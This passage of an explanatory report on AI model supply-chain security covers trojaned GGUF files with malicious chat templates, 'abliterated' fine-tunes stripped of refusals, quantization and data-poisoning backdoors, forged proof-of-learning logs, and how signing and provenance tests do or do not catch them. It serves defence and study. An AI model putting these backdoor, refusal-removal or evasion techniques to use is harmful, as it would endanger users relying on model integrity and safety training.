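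The delay didn't hide everything, though. A GGUF file lists the position and size of each block of weights, so a program can calculate where the file should end:

expected end = start of the weights + the largest value of (position + size)

A little padding is normal, but the first Mir2k file continued for more than 11 megabytes beyond this point. A length check on the first day would have revealed the extra data, even though the template was still clean. Programs such as llama.cpp ignore such data, while the safetensors loader rejects files that contain any. An attacker could evade an early length check by adding the trojan and the malicious template together in a later update.

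People who downloaded the models before 26 November should still delete them, because the files already contained the trojan.

A late change to a template isn't suspicious in itself. In *Update chat templates*, CISCai asked an honest uploader to replace the templates in existing GGUF files because llama.cpp had added support for newer ones. A useful alert would show users which lines changed, so they could tell a formatting fix from a new instruction.

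### Fine-tunes that lose their safety training

A derivative can also be more dangerous than its base model because it no longer refuses harmful requests, often by design. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored", "abliterated" or "heretic". Abliteration builds on a 2024 discovery by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internal machinery can determine whether it refuses. Removing that part makes the model much more likely to answer, and a free tool called Heretic automates the process.

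Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, complied with every harmful request in one set of tests after researchers removed its safety restrictions. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, argues that such a model is just "an answering machine" and that many people have innocent reasons to want one. Hugging Face's policy bans models designed for cyberattacks, but a model with its refusals removed isn't necessarily designed for that. In October, Hugging Face took down a model advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber", while others with similar descriptions stayed up.

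A person who downloads a model advertised as uncensored knows that its refusals have been weakened or removed. Fine-tuning can also do this by accident, which is harder to notice, because it adjusts the same weights that produce refusals. A company that trains a model on its customer service records probably has no harmful requests in the data, so nothing in that training rewards the model for continuing to refuse them.

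Honest fine-tuning can change a model in ways nobody intended. When Egashira and colleagues trained Gemma-2b on ordinary instructions for comparison, its general knowledge score fell from 41.8% to 38.7%. The same kind of training raised Phi-2's score on a test of truthfulness from 41.4% to 51.6%. Neither test measured refusals, but these changes are a good reason not to assume that the base model's safety results still apply. Anyone who needs the fine-tune to refuse certain requests should test it on them.

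The "uncensored" label is also a warning sign for malware, since all five malicious models that Düzgün found were advertised that way. If about 6,500 of 3.27 million repositories (0.2%) have such a label, a malicious model is roughly 500 times as likely to have it as a typical repository (the likelihood ratio). This figure is very rough, because the five models came from only two accounts and the count of labels was four months old. Even if it is right, only about one uncensored model in 1,300 was malicious.

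An attacker has reason to choose this disguise because the original developers don't publish uncensored versions of their models, so people who want one have to get it from someone else.

### Comparing a copy with the original

The best comparison depends on what the uploader claims to have done. A file presented as an unchanged copy of the developer's should have the same hash. A fine-tune or quantized copy will have a different hash even if the uploader has described it accurately, so you can't tell from the mismatch whether it is safe.

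If someone has only renamed or repackaged the weights, a program can compare them with the original block by block. The same method can test some claims about fine-tunes. For example, if an uploader says a full model is the base with a rank-16 adapter added, the difference W′ − W should have rank at most 16 in every matrix, apart from rounding errors. A higher rank means something else has changed. A match confirms the description, but the adapter could still contain a backdoor.

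For a quantized copy, the strongest test is to repeat the conversion from the developer's weights with the same program version and settings, then compare the results. GGUF's k-quants normally need no extra data, so the weights should match. Some other formats use sample text to decide how to round, so the uploader would have to publish that text for this test to work. If the exact settings are unknown, a rougher test is to convert the quantized weights back to ordinary numbers and check that each is within about half a rounding step of the original. A fine-tune passed off as a plain copy would probably fail this test in many places.

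The chat template in the downloaded file needs to be compared separately with the developer's version. Pillar Security warns that an attacker can make a repository show a clean template online. According to the page for *Chat Template Editor*, a tool for viewing and editing templates, Hugging Face supplies the template from just one of a repository's GGUF files, which may not be the one the user downloaded. Fogel and colleagues have published a program that extracts the template and compares it with the developer's version. Users can also have llama.cpp load a reviewed template from a separate file instead of the built-in one.

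Düzgün's free scanner, gguf-radar, checks the template and the data after the weights, and can write a clean copy of the file. KIberblick recommended reading the scanner's code and running it on an isolated machine, because the tool had been public for only two days and KIberblick hadn't tested it.

Avoiding a stranger's quantized copy is often simpler. Some developers publish official GGUF files. If not, a user can download the developer's full-precision weights and convert them at home, which shrinks an 8-billion-parameter model from about 16 gigabytes to 4 or 5 in a 4-bit format. Either way, the user no longer has to trust a stranger's conversion, but still has to trust whoever made a fine-tune, since its weights may be among those that misbehave only after conversion.

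## What does a cryptographic signature on a model prove?

A valid signature proves that whoever controlled a particular key or login signed exactly these files. It shows that the files are unaltered since signing and, if the user already knows whose signature to expect, who they come from. It is not evidence that the model behaves well. Few publishers sign their models so far, and users usually have to check signatures themselves in a separate step.

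### What a hash and a pinned revision can do

A SHA-256 hash is a 64-character code computed from a file of any size, and finding a second file with the same code should be practically impossible. A company that has tested a model can save the model file's hash and later confirm that a server is loading the same file.

Revision pinning does much the same for a whole repository. Git calculates a commit's hash from the contents it records, so an uploader can't change the files without producing a new commit hash. But a pinned program doesn't receive fixes until someone updates the pin.

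Both methods need a trustworthy first copy. Mir2k's files contained the trojan from the start, so pinning them would not have helped. Pinning also relies on the server to send the requested version. A user who doesn't trust the server has to hash the downloaded files and compare the result with a hash from somewhere other than the model's own page.

A signature saves the user from having to get a new hash from a separate, trusted source for every release. The user gets the publisher's key or login name from such a source once, and can then check every release the publisher signs.

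### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. In OMS, one signature covers the weights, settings, tokenizer and other files together (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). Signing each file separately would let someone combine files from different releases, such as new weights with an old template, and every signature would still be valid.

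The process has five steps:

1. The publisher's program hashes every file in the model's folder. It can split very large files into pieces and hash several at once.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about files, and signs the statement.
4. It saves the statement, the signature and the information needed to check them as a bundle in one small file, usually called model.sig. The publisher uploads this file with the model, whose own files stay the same.
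5. The user's program checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

Hashing takes up nearly all the time needed to sign or verify a model. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) timed the process on a server with 128 virtual processors. Hashing and signing the 30 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-8B took 1.5 seconds, partly because the server kept the files in memory. The 2.3 terabytes of Llama-3.1-405B didn't fit in memory and took 32 minutes. Apart from hashing, signing took less than a second and verification about six milliseconds. A laptop would be slower, but downloading a model would normally take much longer than checking it.

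### One changed byte and one added file

Suppose that a publisher signs a model with three files. An attacker then changes one byte of the chat template in one copy, and adds a script called start.bat to another. With invented hashes, cut to four characters, a verifier would find:

| File | Signed manifest | Copy with the changed template | Copy with the added file |
|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | 51c0 | 51c0 | 51c0 |
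| chat_template.jinja | a7e2 | **0f94** | a7e2 |
| model.safetensors | c83d | c83d | c83d |
| start.bat | Not listed | Not present | **6b1a** |
| Result | – | Fails | Fails |

The attacker could edit the manifest to match the new template, but this would invalidate the signature, which covers the manifest. The attacker could also replace model.sig with their own signature for the altered folder. The hashes would then match and the new signature would be valid, so only a user who checks the signer's identity would notice.

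The copy with the added file fails the check because the folder has to match the manifest exactly. Deleting a file also makes the check fail. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) shows this with a signed IBM model, which fails with the message "Signature mismatch" after config.json is deleted.

According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.1.0 of the signing tool added an option to loosen these checks by ignoring files that aren't in the manifest. With that option on, the copy containing start.bat would pass. The publisher can also leave files out when signing, and the tool can then skip them automatically during verification. A successful result applies only to the files in the manifest, so a careful user will check which files it lists.

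Signing only some of a model's files seems to be common. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes deployments that sign components such as the weights, while people keep editing the unsigned templates and settings. Its attack uses those templates. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent it. A GGUF file contains both the template and the weights, so a signature on the file covers both.

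### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

The publisher signs a model with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. OMS lets the publisher choose how to link the public key to a person or organisation.

Traditionally, a publisher signs with one private key for years and publishes the matching public key, often inside a certificate. NVIDIA does this for its model catalogue, and users download the certificate from NVIDIA's website. Someone who steals the private key can sign malicious models until the publisher finds out and tells everyone to stop accepting the key. Google, which helped develop the signing tool, argues that the average developer doesn't want to look after keys and replace them after a theft.

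Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, avoids long-lived keys:

1. The signer logs in with an existing account at Google, GitHub or Microsoft, or an automated build system proves its own identity.
2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys for this one signature.
3. Sigstore checks the login and issues a certificate that connects the new public key to it. Meiklejohn and colleagues give ten minutes as a typical lifetime.
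4. The program signs the model and records the signature and certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's public log.
5. Rekor returns a proof that the entry is in the log, and the program no longer needs the private key.

A thief who finds the private key the next day can't use it, because the certificate has expired. The original signature remains valid because the log shows that the signer made it before the certificate expired.

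Rekor's proof that an entry is in its log is short even if the log is huge. Rekor hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. The proof contains only the neighbouring hash at each level. A log with a billion entries has about 30 levels, so the proof needs about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

The log accepts signatures on malicious models as readily as on harmless ones, but it makes misuse visible. If a rogue employee or a thief signs a model with IBM's identity, the entry stays public, and IBM can find it if someone there watches the log. Red Hat's *rh model signing*, the manual for its version of the tool, tells signers to watch the log and says an automatic monitor is still in development. The log is also a problem for hobbyists who want to stay anonymous, since their login name goes into a public record that nobody can delete.

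### Knowing whose signature to expect

Anyone with a Google account can get a valid Sigstore certificate. The stranger who set up facebook-llama could have signed its files with a throwaway email address, and a program that checked only whether the signature was valid would have accepted them.

The signing tool therefore makes the user state the expected identity. For example, IBM tells users of its Granite models to check for the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and for IBM's own login service. Users need to check both because a different login service might accept the same address without checking who owns it. Red Hat's manual explains that verification, unlike signing, has no sensible default settings.

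Users need to get this identity from a source the attacker doesn't control. An impostor can write "verify with granite-models@gmail.com" on a model card, and everyone who follows the instructions will see a successful result. IBM's own website is a much better source. In a post to a security mailing list, Josefsson (2026) argues that newer signing tools no longer address the problem of distributing public keys, which the older system PGP at least attempts to solve. Sigstore replaces a long key with a login name, which is easier to recognise, but people still have to find out which name is right.

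A company can decide once, for all its staff, which signers to trust. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) advises users to check the signer's identity against their organisation's policy before checking the files. A company might list ten publishers and the identity it expects from each, then reject everything else automatically.

A person trying a model from an unknown uploader has no expected identity to check the signature against. The signature gives them no reason to trust today's version, but it can show whether next month's update comes from the same login, which would reveal some takeovers.

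The program that checks the signature also has to work. In version 1.0 of the signing tool, the verification command could report success even when verification had failed. Sigstore fixed this in version 1.0.1, but the signature would have given no protection to anyone who relied on the old message.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows the "Signed" badge on these models' pages and gives the commands for checking a signature. IBM signs Granite models but still calls signing experimental.

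OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that Kaggle has tested to make signing more automatic. People upload models as usual, and Kaggle signs them with the uploader's Kaggle identity, checks the signature, and shows the result on the model's page. This would be much easier for hobbyists than learning to use a signing tool.

Hugging Face supports signed git commits, which let an uploader sign each change to a repository with a PGP-type key. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found signed commits on fewer than 2% of the hub's models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found no stated policy on signing at Hugging Face. Uploaders can add an OMS signature to a repository like any other file, but nobody appears to have published how many do.

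A signature on a model gives no protection unless someone checks it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes that machine-learning libraries sign models automatically when saving them, and that hubs verify signatures on upload. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), enforcing signatures when a server downloads a model is still manual. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an add-on for Kubernetes, a system for running programs on many machines, that checks a model before the program using it starts. An administrator has to install the add-on and choose which programs it applies to. The code that Nguyen and colleagues collected from GitHub included no recurring pattern that checked a hash or signature.

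### What happened on PyPI and npm

Software registries have tried signing for longer than AI model registries have. PyPI let people upload PGP signatures with their Python packages, but few did, and users couldn't verify many of the signatures. PyPI eventually removed the feature. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, requires a PGP signature on every package.

Newer methods are less work for developers. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) describes trusted publishing, which both npm and PyPI offer. The developer registers an automated build process with the registry, and that process publishes new versions under its own identity instead of using a stored password or token. A release can also include an attestation, a record of the process that produced it, signed with one of Sigstore's short-lived certificates.

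Adoption is still low. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) found that between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages on npm, PyPI, Crates.io and RubyGems had attestations for their latest release. These figures weight obscure and popular packages equally, so the share of downloads with an attestation could be quite different. Even security tools don't always use the new methods. PyPI's page for Red Hat's version of the model-signing tool shows that the company uploaded version 1.0.1 without trusted publishing.

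Developers interviewed for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) complained about practical obstacles: limits on how many signatures Sigstore's public service would accept, outdated documentation and poor offline support.

Model hubs would probably see similar signing rates if they left signing up to uploaders. Signing every upload automatically, as Kaggle's prototype does, would bring the rate close to 100%. npm already signs each release with the registry's own key. But a signature that everyone gets automatically proves less, as in the case of the stolen account below.

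### Four attacks

Signing works best against a tampered mirror, a copy of a hub that an attacker has altered. The altered files don't match the manifest, and the attacker can't sign a new manifest as the publisher. The signature is valid wherever the user downloads the model, so the same check would help if someone broke into the hub itself. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, users had to rely on the company's statement that it had seen no tampering with public models. If the publishers had signed those models, users could have checked the files themselves.

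An impostor with a look-alike account can sign files too, so checking the signature exposes the impostor only if the user knows which identity to expect. OpenSSF's case study is therefore too optimistic about signing, which it describes as meaning "no more guessing" whether a model came from Meta or a spoofed account. Someone who believes that Open-OSS belongs to OpenAI will probably believe the same of a similar email address.

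A missing signature would expose an impostor if the real company were known to sign everything. In general it means very little. If 2% of harmless models have a signature and no malicious ones do, the likelihood ratio for an unsigned model is:

1 / 0.98 = 1.02

The odds that the model is malicious rise by only 2%.

Whether a signature protects against a stolen publishing account depends on where the publisher signs. If the hub signs uploads automatically with the account's identity, the thief's files will get a valid signature from the right account. If the publisher signs on its own build system with a separate identity, a thief with a stolen Hugging Face token can upload a malicious model but can't sign it as the publisher, so verification will fail for anyone who checks.

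The earlier example of a well-known publisher gives an idea of the benefit. It assumed a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that the owner is malicious and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a takeover, for a total risk of about 1 in 9,900. Suppose that only one thief in ten also manages to misuse the separate signing identity. For a user who always checks, the risk becomes:

1/1,000,000 + 1/100,000 ≈ 1/91,000

That is about nine times lower, but there would be no reduction if the thief got in through the build system, as happened with Ultralytics, because the publisher's own system would then sign the malicious version. A thief could also put back an old release with a known flaw. Its signature would still be valid, so users need to check the version as well.

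Signing doesn't protect users from a backdoor that an honest publisher has missed. If a company unknowingly trains on 250 poisoned documents, the signature will only confirm that users received the backdoored model the company released. Poisoned data can enter training even when the infrastructure is secure, so Google's announcement goes too far in saying that signing guarantees every user can trust the model if the training infrastructure is trustworthy.

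### Signatures on quantized copies

The signature on a developer's full-precision weights doesn't cover a quantized copy, because the copy has a different hash. The volunteer who made the copy can sign it, but this proves only who made it. Liu and Tsai point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) that a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored copy just as easily.

Repeating the conversion would show that one file was made from the other, but this is difficult. Liu and Tsai examined the 198 repositories that contained GGUF weights among the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion exactly, so an outsider could not verify any of them from the published information.

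The missing details can be as small as when a program rounds. To calculate a × b + c, some programs round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others round only once, at the end. The results can differ in the last digit, which is sometimes enough to change how the converter rounds a block of weights. Liu and Tsai examined four repositories that published most of their settings and couldn't reproduce any of the common 4-bit files from the model card alone. After they supplied the rounding behaviour and, for some models, the precision used for each part, seven of eight test files matched exactly on ordinary PC processors.

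A verifier can't simply accept a near match. Liu and Tsai found that random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights could be indistinguishable from the normal differences between computers, and their statistical test also missed a targeted edit. A better solution is a compiler setting that made the results identical on every system they tested and increased prediction error by 0.06%. It isn't the default in llama.cpp, the program most people use for conversion.

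An exact match would still not detect the quantization attack by Egashira and colleagues, in which an honest conversion produces the harmful copy.

### The argument for signing, and the objections

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that hubs should adopt signing now even though it can't prevent most attacks. Security experts have never managed to stop malware, stolen passwords or misleading names altogether, so it makes sense to aim for detection. The paper's main precedent is Certificate Transparency, which followed a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Certificate companies now record the certificates they issue in public logs, where website owners can look for ones they never requested. This makes a false certificate much harder to hide, although one can still be issued.

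They also respond to people who think signing takes too much computation, is premature or is less urgent than other problems. Their timings answer the first objection well for most models. Frequent updates could make signing more of a burden, since *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every fine-tune or quantized copy needs new hashes and a new signature. But even half an hour of hashing is small compared with the computation needed to train a model with 405 billion parameters.

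The concern that the tools were unfinished was fair in 2025, when the first stable version could report a failed check as a success. Meiklejohn and colleagues reply that hubs can adopt signing without waiting for every machine-learning library to support it. NVIDIA's catalogue supports their case, although signing is easier for a company with its own models than for a hub that accepts uploads from anyone.

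The hardest objection to answer is that signing models isn't urgent. Most of the known attacks on Hugging Face came from accounts that the attackers had created, and they could have signed their malware for free. Requiring signatures would have stopped few of these attacks unless users also had a list of publishers they trusted. A "Signed" badge could make things worse if people take it to mean "Safe", as many did with Keras's safe mode. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a box-ticking exercise that creates a false sense of transparency.

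Signing therefore matters more for a bank that uses models from five known companies than for a hobbyist who tries a new uncensored fine-tune every week. The bank can look up each company's signing identity once and set its servers to reject any model that none of them signed. For the hobbyist, a signature from an unknown uploader adds almost nothing to the username already on the page.

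## Can a model's origin and training history be verified?

Outsiders can often work out which model a fine-tune came from, but they can rarely check how it was trained. A signature only identifies who released a file. Evidence about the file's history ranges from the uploader's own description to a mathematical proof that can take minutes to compute for each training step.

### Model cards and bills of materials

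The weakest evidence is a plain statement. A model card is mostly free text, while an AI bill of materials puts similar information into a fixed format that programs can read, much as a software bill of materials does for a program's components. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX treats a model as a component with a name, version, supplier and licence, and can attach details of its datasets, performance and limitations. The AI profile in SPDX 3.0 includes fields for model type, training settings (hyperparameters), data preparation, energy use, limitations and a safety risk assessment.

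Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used a tool from the security foundation OWASP to generate a CycloneDX record for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The tool fills in what it can find in the model's repository and scores the record out of 100. The average score was 54, and no model scored above 68.7.

| Field | Records that include it |
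|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Hyperparameters | 25% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| A description that isn't just a placeholder | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The scores make most models look better documented than they are. Every record got the full 20 points for required fields, which include the record's own serial number. Nearly every record also got credit for having a description, although only 211 contained a meaningful one. The zero for intended use probably reflects the tool more than the uploaders, since many model cards discuss intended use in ordinary prose. Uploaders have less excuse for the missing datasets, because Hugging Face's metadata has an entry for them.

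Information about parent models is often missing too. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that over 60% of models on the hub don't document a parent.

A complete record may also be false, or describe a different file. The 269 models with the top score include many GGUF copies of famous models such as Llama and Qwen. Their records may describe the original accurately and in detail but include nothing about what the person who converted it did. The uploader of the fake Privacy Filter copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, and a bill of materials generated from that copy would have looked about as good as one generated from OpenAI's. A thorough record is therefore very weak evidence that a model is safe, because an attacker can easily copy one.

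### Signed records of training

A signed attestation at least ties the claims to whoever signed it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from OpenSSF, grades attestations by how hard they are to forge. OpenSSF designed it for ordinary software, but training also turns a set of inputs into a file, so the levels apply fairly well to models.

| SLSA build level | What it requires | What it would mean for a fine-tune |
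|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how someone built the file | The uploader lists the base model, dataset, code and settings |
| 2 | A hosted service that creates and signs the record | A cloud training service signs the list, so the uploader can't quietly edit it |
| 3 | A service that also isolates each build and protects its signing key | A malicious training script can't forge the record or interfere with another customer's run |

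The record is usually an in-toto statement, which identifies the finished file by its hash and describes the inputs, the settings and the service that produced it. If the base model has its own statement, a user can trace the history back another step. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that developers work up to this in stages, first signing finished models, then linking the signatures on inputs and outputs, and finally adding structured attestations that a program can check against a company's policy.

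Even at level 3, the service attests only to the process. If an uploader supplies a poisoned dataset, the record will contain the dataset's correct hash but won't show that it was poisoned. A hobbyist who trains an adapter on a home computer can't get past level 1, however honest they are.

Several research systems generate such records automatically. Erfan and colleagues describe two of them. AIBoMGen produces a signed bill of materials during training, and Intel's Atlas combines secure hardware with public logs to record a model's history.

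*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a longer chain of records that covers the training data, the weights, any quantized copy, the server that runs the model and each answer it gives. Each record includes the hash of the previous one. The provider also combines the hashes of all the training documents in a tree, so it can prove that a particular document was in the collection without revealing the others.

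This is an Internet-Draft that one person, Sharif, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, so its presence on the IETF's website is not an endorsement. The draft is dated 31 March 2026 and expires on 2 October. Its list of EU and US rules that the scheme would help companies follow is Sharif's own interpretation.

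Some of the proposed checks would prove less than they seem to. The training record includes the number of documents a poisoning screen flagged, but a signature on a count of zero proves only that the provider reported zero. The quantization record lists the rounding error in each layer so that users can reject a copy with unusually large errors. That check wouldn't catch the original quantization attack by Egashira and colleagues, in which every altered weight rounds to its nearest allowed value in the normal way.

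### Logs of the training run

A developer could also try to prove that a training run took place as described. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposes a detailed log for this. The developer saves the weights every k steps and records which data the model saw in between. To check part of the log, a verifier loads the saved weights Wₜ, repeats the next k steps and compares the result, W′ₜ₊ₖ, with the next saved weights:

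d(Wₜ₊ₖ, W′ₜ₊ₖ) < δ

Here d is the distance between two sets of weights, and δ is the largest difference the verifier will accept. δ can't be zero, because the same training step gives slightly different results on different hardware. Repeating every step would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier checks only the largest updates from each pass through the data. This assumes that a forger would need a few suspiciously large updates.

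The scheme works only if faking a log for a finished model takes at least as much work as training it. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) challenged that condition within months. One of its attacks draws a straight line from some starting weights to the finished model and saves points along it. Suppose the two ends are 100 units apart and δ is 0.5. If the saved points divide the line into 1,000 equal gaps, each point is 0.1 from the next. The forger then makes up training data that hardly changes the weights. When the verifier repeats the training from one saved point to the next, the weights barely move, so they end up about 0.1 from the next point. The check passes because this distance is less than δ.

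Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that a verifier could block this attack by using shorter intervals and a smaller δ. They then developed attacks that needed much less computation and worked across different settings. Checking only the largest updates is itself a weakness, because a forger can include some large, honest updates for the verifier to find and fake the others. Jia had led the original proposal, but the team concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how training works.

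A fake training log could be worse than none for someone worried about poisoned data, because a dishonest publisher could use it to leave the poisoned examples out of the record. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that a successful forgery would make a model appear to have been both trained and not trained on the same examples.

A later idea, proof-of-training-data, makes forgery harder by also testing what the model has memorized. A model is usually better at predicting text it has just trained on, so if the next saved weights show no such improvement on a claimed batch, the model probably wasn't trained on it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a 2023 protocol that combines such tests with a fixed starting point and data order. Its designers tested it against individual attacks but not against several at once.

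### Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation on secret data gave a certain result, without revealing the data. It allows no margin of error for a forger to exploit, so the straight-line trick wouldn't work. Its drawback is the amount of computation it requires.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, an image classifier much smaller than a modern language model. At that speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

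Proving how an adapter was trained takes much less computation because fewer weights change. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of about 17 seconds per step for a rank-8 adapter and 31 seconds for rank 16, so a 10,000-step run would take about 47 or 87 hours to prove. A laptop can check the final proof in about 0.2 seconds. A hospital or bank might well pay for such a proof, but few hobbyists would.

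Liang and colleagues reached models with 13 billion parameters by proving something easier. Their system is named as a proof of training, but it proves a finished model's score on a test:

1. An auditor chooses what to measure, such as how well the model predicts text.
2. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts. The developer can no longer adjust the model to suit them.
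4. The developer runs the test and proves that the committed weights produced the stated score.

For the largest model, generating the proof took 131 seconds and checking it took less than half a second, although these timings cover only the network's main operations. Such a proof could be very useful for a company that keeps its weights secret. It adds little for an open-weight model, since anyone with the right hardware can download the model and run the test. Like any other test score, the result also can't be used to detect a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the test texts.

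Secure hardware is a more realistic option for training large models. Some processors can run a program in an encrypted area of memory and sign a statement of which code they ran. AICert, another system that Erfan and colleagues describe, uses this to link the training settings and dataset hashes to the finished model. The processor trains the model normally instead of producing a mathematical proof of each step, so this method adds far less computation.

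But the user then has to trust the chip, which may be in the developer's own office. In 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract Intel's attestation keys using under $1,000 of equipment. A forger with such a key could sign a record of a training run that never happened. The evidence is better if the hardware belongs to a cloud company with no stake in the model.

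### Testing descent from the weights

These methods need the developer's cooperation, and most models already on Hugging Face have no such records. The weights can still show whether one model came from another.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary. Each layer has thousands of units, and the random numbers at the start of training influence which unit learns what. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in the same positions. There is no reason to expect two models trained from separate random starts to have similar units in the same positions.

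For each layer, the test pairs every unit in model A with a unit in model B so that the weights of the pairs are as similar as possible overall. If π(i) is the position in B of the unit paired with A's unit i, and each layer has h units, the test statistic is Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 Σ(π(i) − i)² / [h(h² − 1)]

With five units, partners in positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 give r = 1, while partners in positions 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 give r = −0.3. Llama 2 7B has 11,008 of these units per layer, so r would rarely be further from zero than 0.03 for unrelated models. The test converts each layer's r into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would agree at least this much by chance, and then combines the p-values from all the layers.

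Zhu and colleagues tried this test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. The p-values were extremely small for all 69 related pairs, including those with Llemma, a descendant of Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens. The user sets the false-alarm rate by choosing a p-value threshold. With a threshold of 0.001, the test would wrongly link one unrelated pair in 1,000 on average. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2 70B.

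Anyone can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units and their connections, which doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test. Each unit in these models computes two numbers and multiplies them, so anyone shuffling the units has to move both parts together. The second test matches the units of one model to those of the other, once using each part, and checks whether the two sets of matches agree. It still detected the relationship after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch, but it doesn't give exact p-values.

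Neither test detects distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. Zhu and colleagues count the new model as independent because it starts from its own random weights, even though it may have learned much of the other model's behaviour.

Bin Adil and Aamir have built a tool for everyday use that compares a model with 37 known base models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads a sample of 100 to 300 megabytes, which takes about two minutes. In a test with eight possible parents, it identified the right one for all 13 models and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The test was small, so the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%. Because a false alarm can amount to a public accusation of theft, the tool gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear.

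The tool also works on many GGUF files. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model. If the user supplies the likely parents of a merge, the tool can estimate their mixing weights. For one merge, its estimates were within 0.011 of the author's published weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for the three parents. Shuffling a model's units defeats three of the tool's four measures.

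But these tests establish only whether two models are related. They are good at exposing a file that has nothing to do with its supposed base model, but poor at detecting tampering, which also matters to a security-minded user. At 4 bits, the tool can't reliably distinguish a plain quantized copy from a copy of a lightly fine-tuned model. It also classified Nous-Hermes, a fine-tune of Llama 2, as a plain copy because their similarity was 0.9998. A backdoor might need no larger change than that. PoisonGPT would presumably have passed as a relative of GPT-J, correctly, because it was a modified copy of that model.

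### Testing descent from the answers

If a model is available only through an online service, a tester can compare answers instead. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same T prompts and measure how often they choose the same next token:

μ = number of matching tokens / T

The prompts are random sequences without an obvious continuation, since almost any model would complete "To be or not to" the same way. The tester also compares the suspected descendant with a set of unrelated control models. If it matches the supposed parent significantly more often than it matches any control, the tester concludes that it is a descendant. For example, if a model matched the supposed parent on 62% of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 48%, the gap would be more than six standard errors.

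The researchers tested the method on over 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Between 90% and 95% of the relationships it reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real ones. Using more prompts reduces errors due to chance, but other errors have different causes. For instance, two medical models might give similar answers because their developers trained them on similar data, and heavy fine-tuning can hide a real relationship. The researchers didn't test the method against someone who deliberately altered a model's answers to avoid detection.

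### What EU and US rules ask for

Official rules mostly require documents rather than proof. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models can skip much of the documentation unless the model poses a "systemic risk", but they still need the summary and the copyright policy. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

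Hobbyists are very unlikely to be affected. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so to become a provider, a person would have to fine-tune all of its weights on roughly 5 trillion more, while a hobbyist might use a few million.

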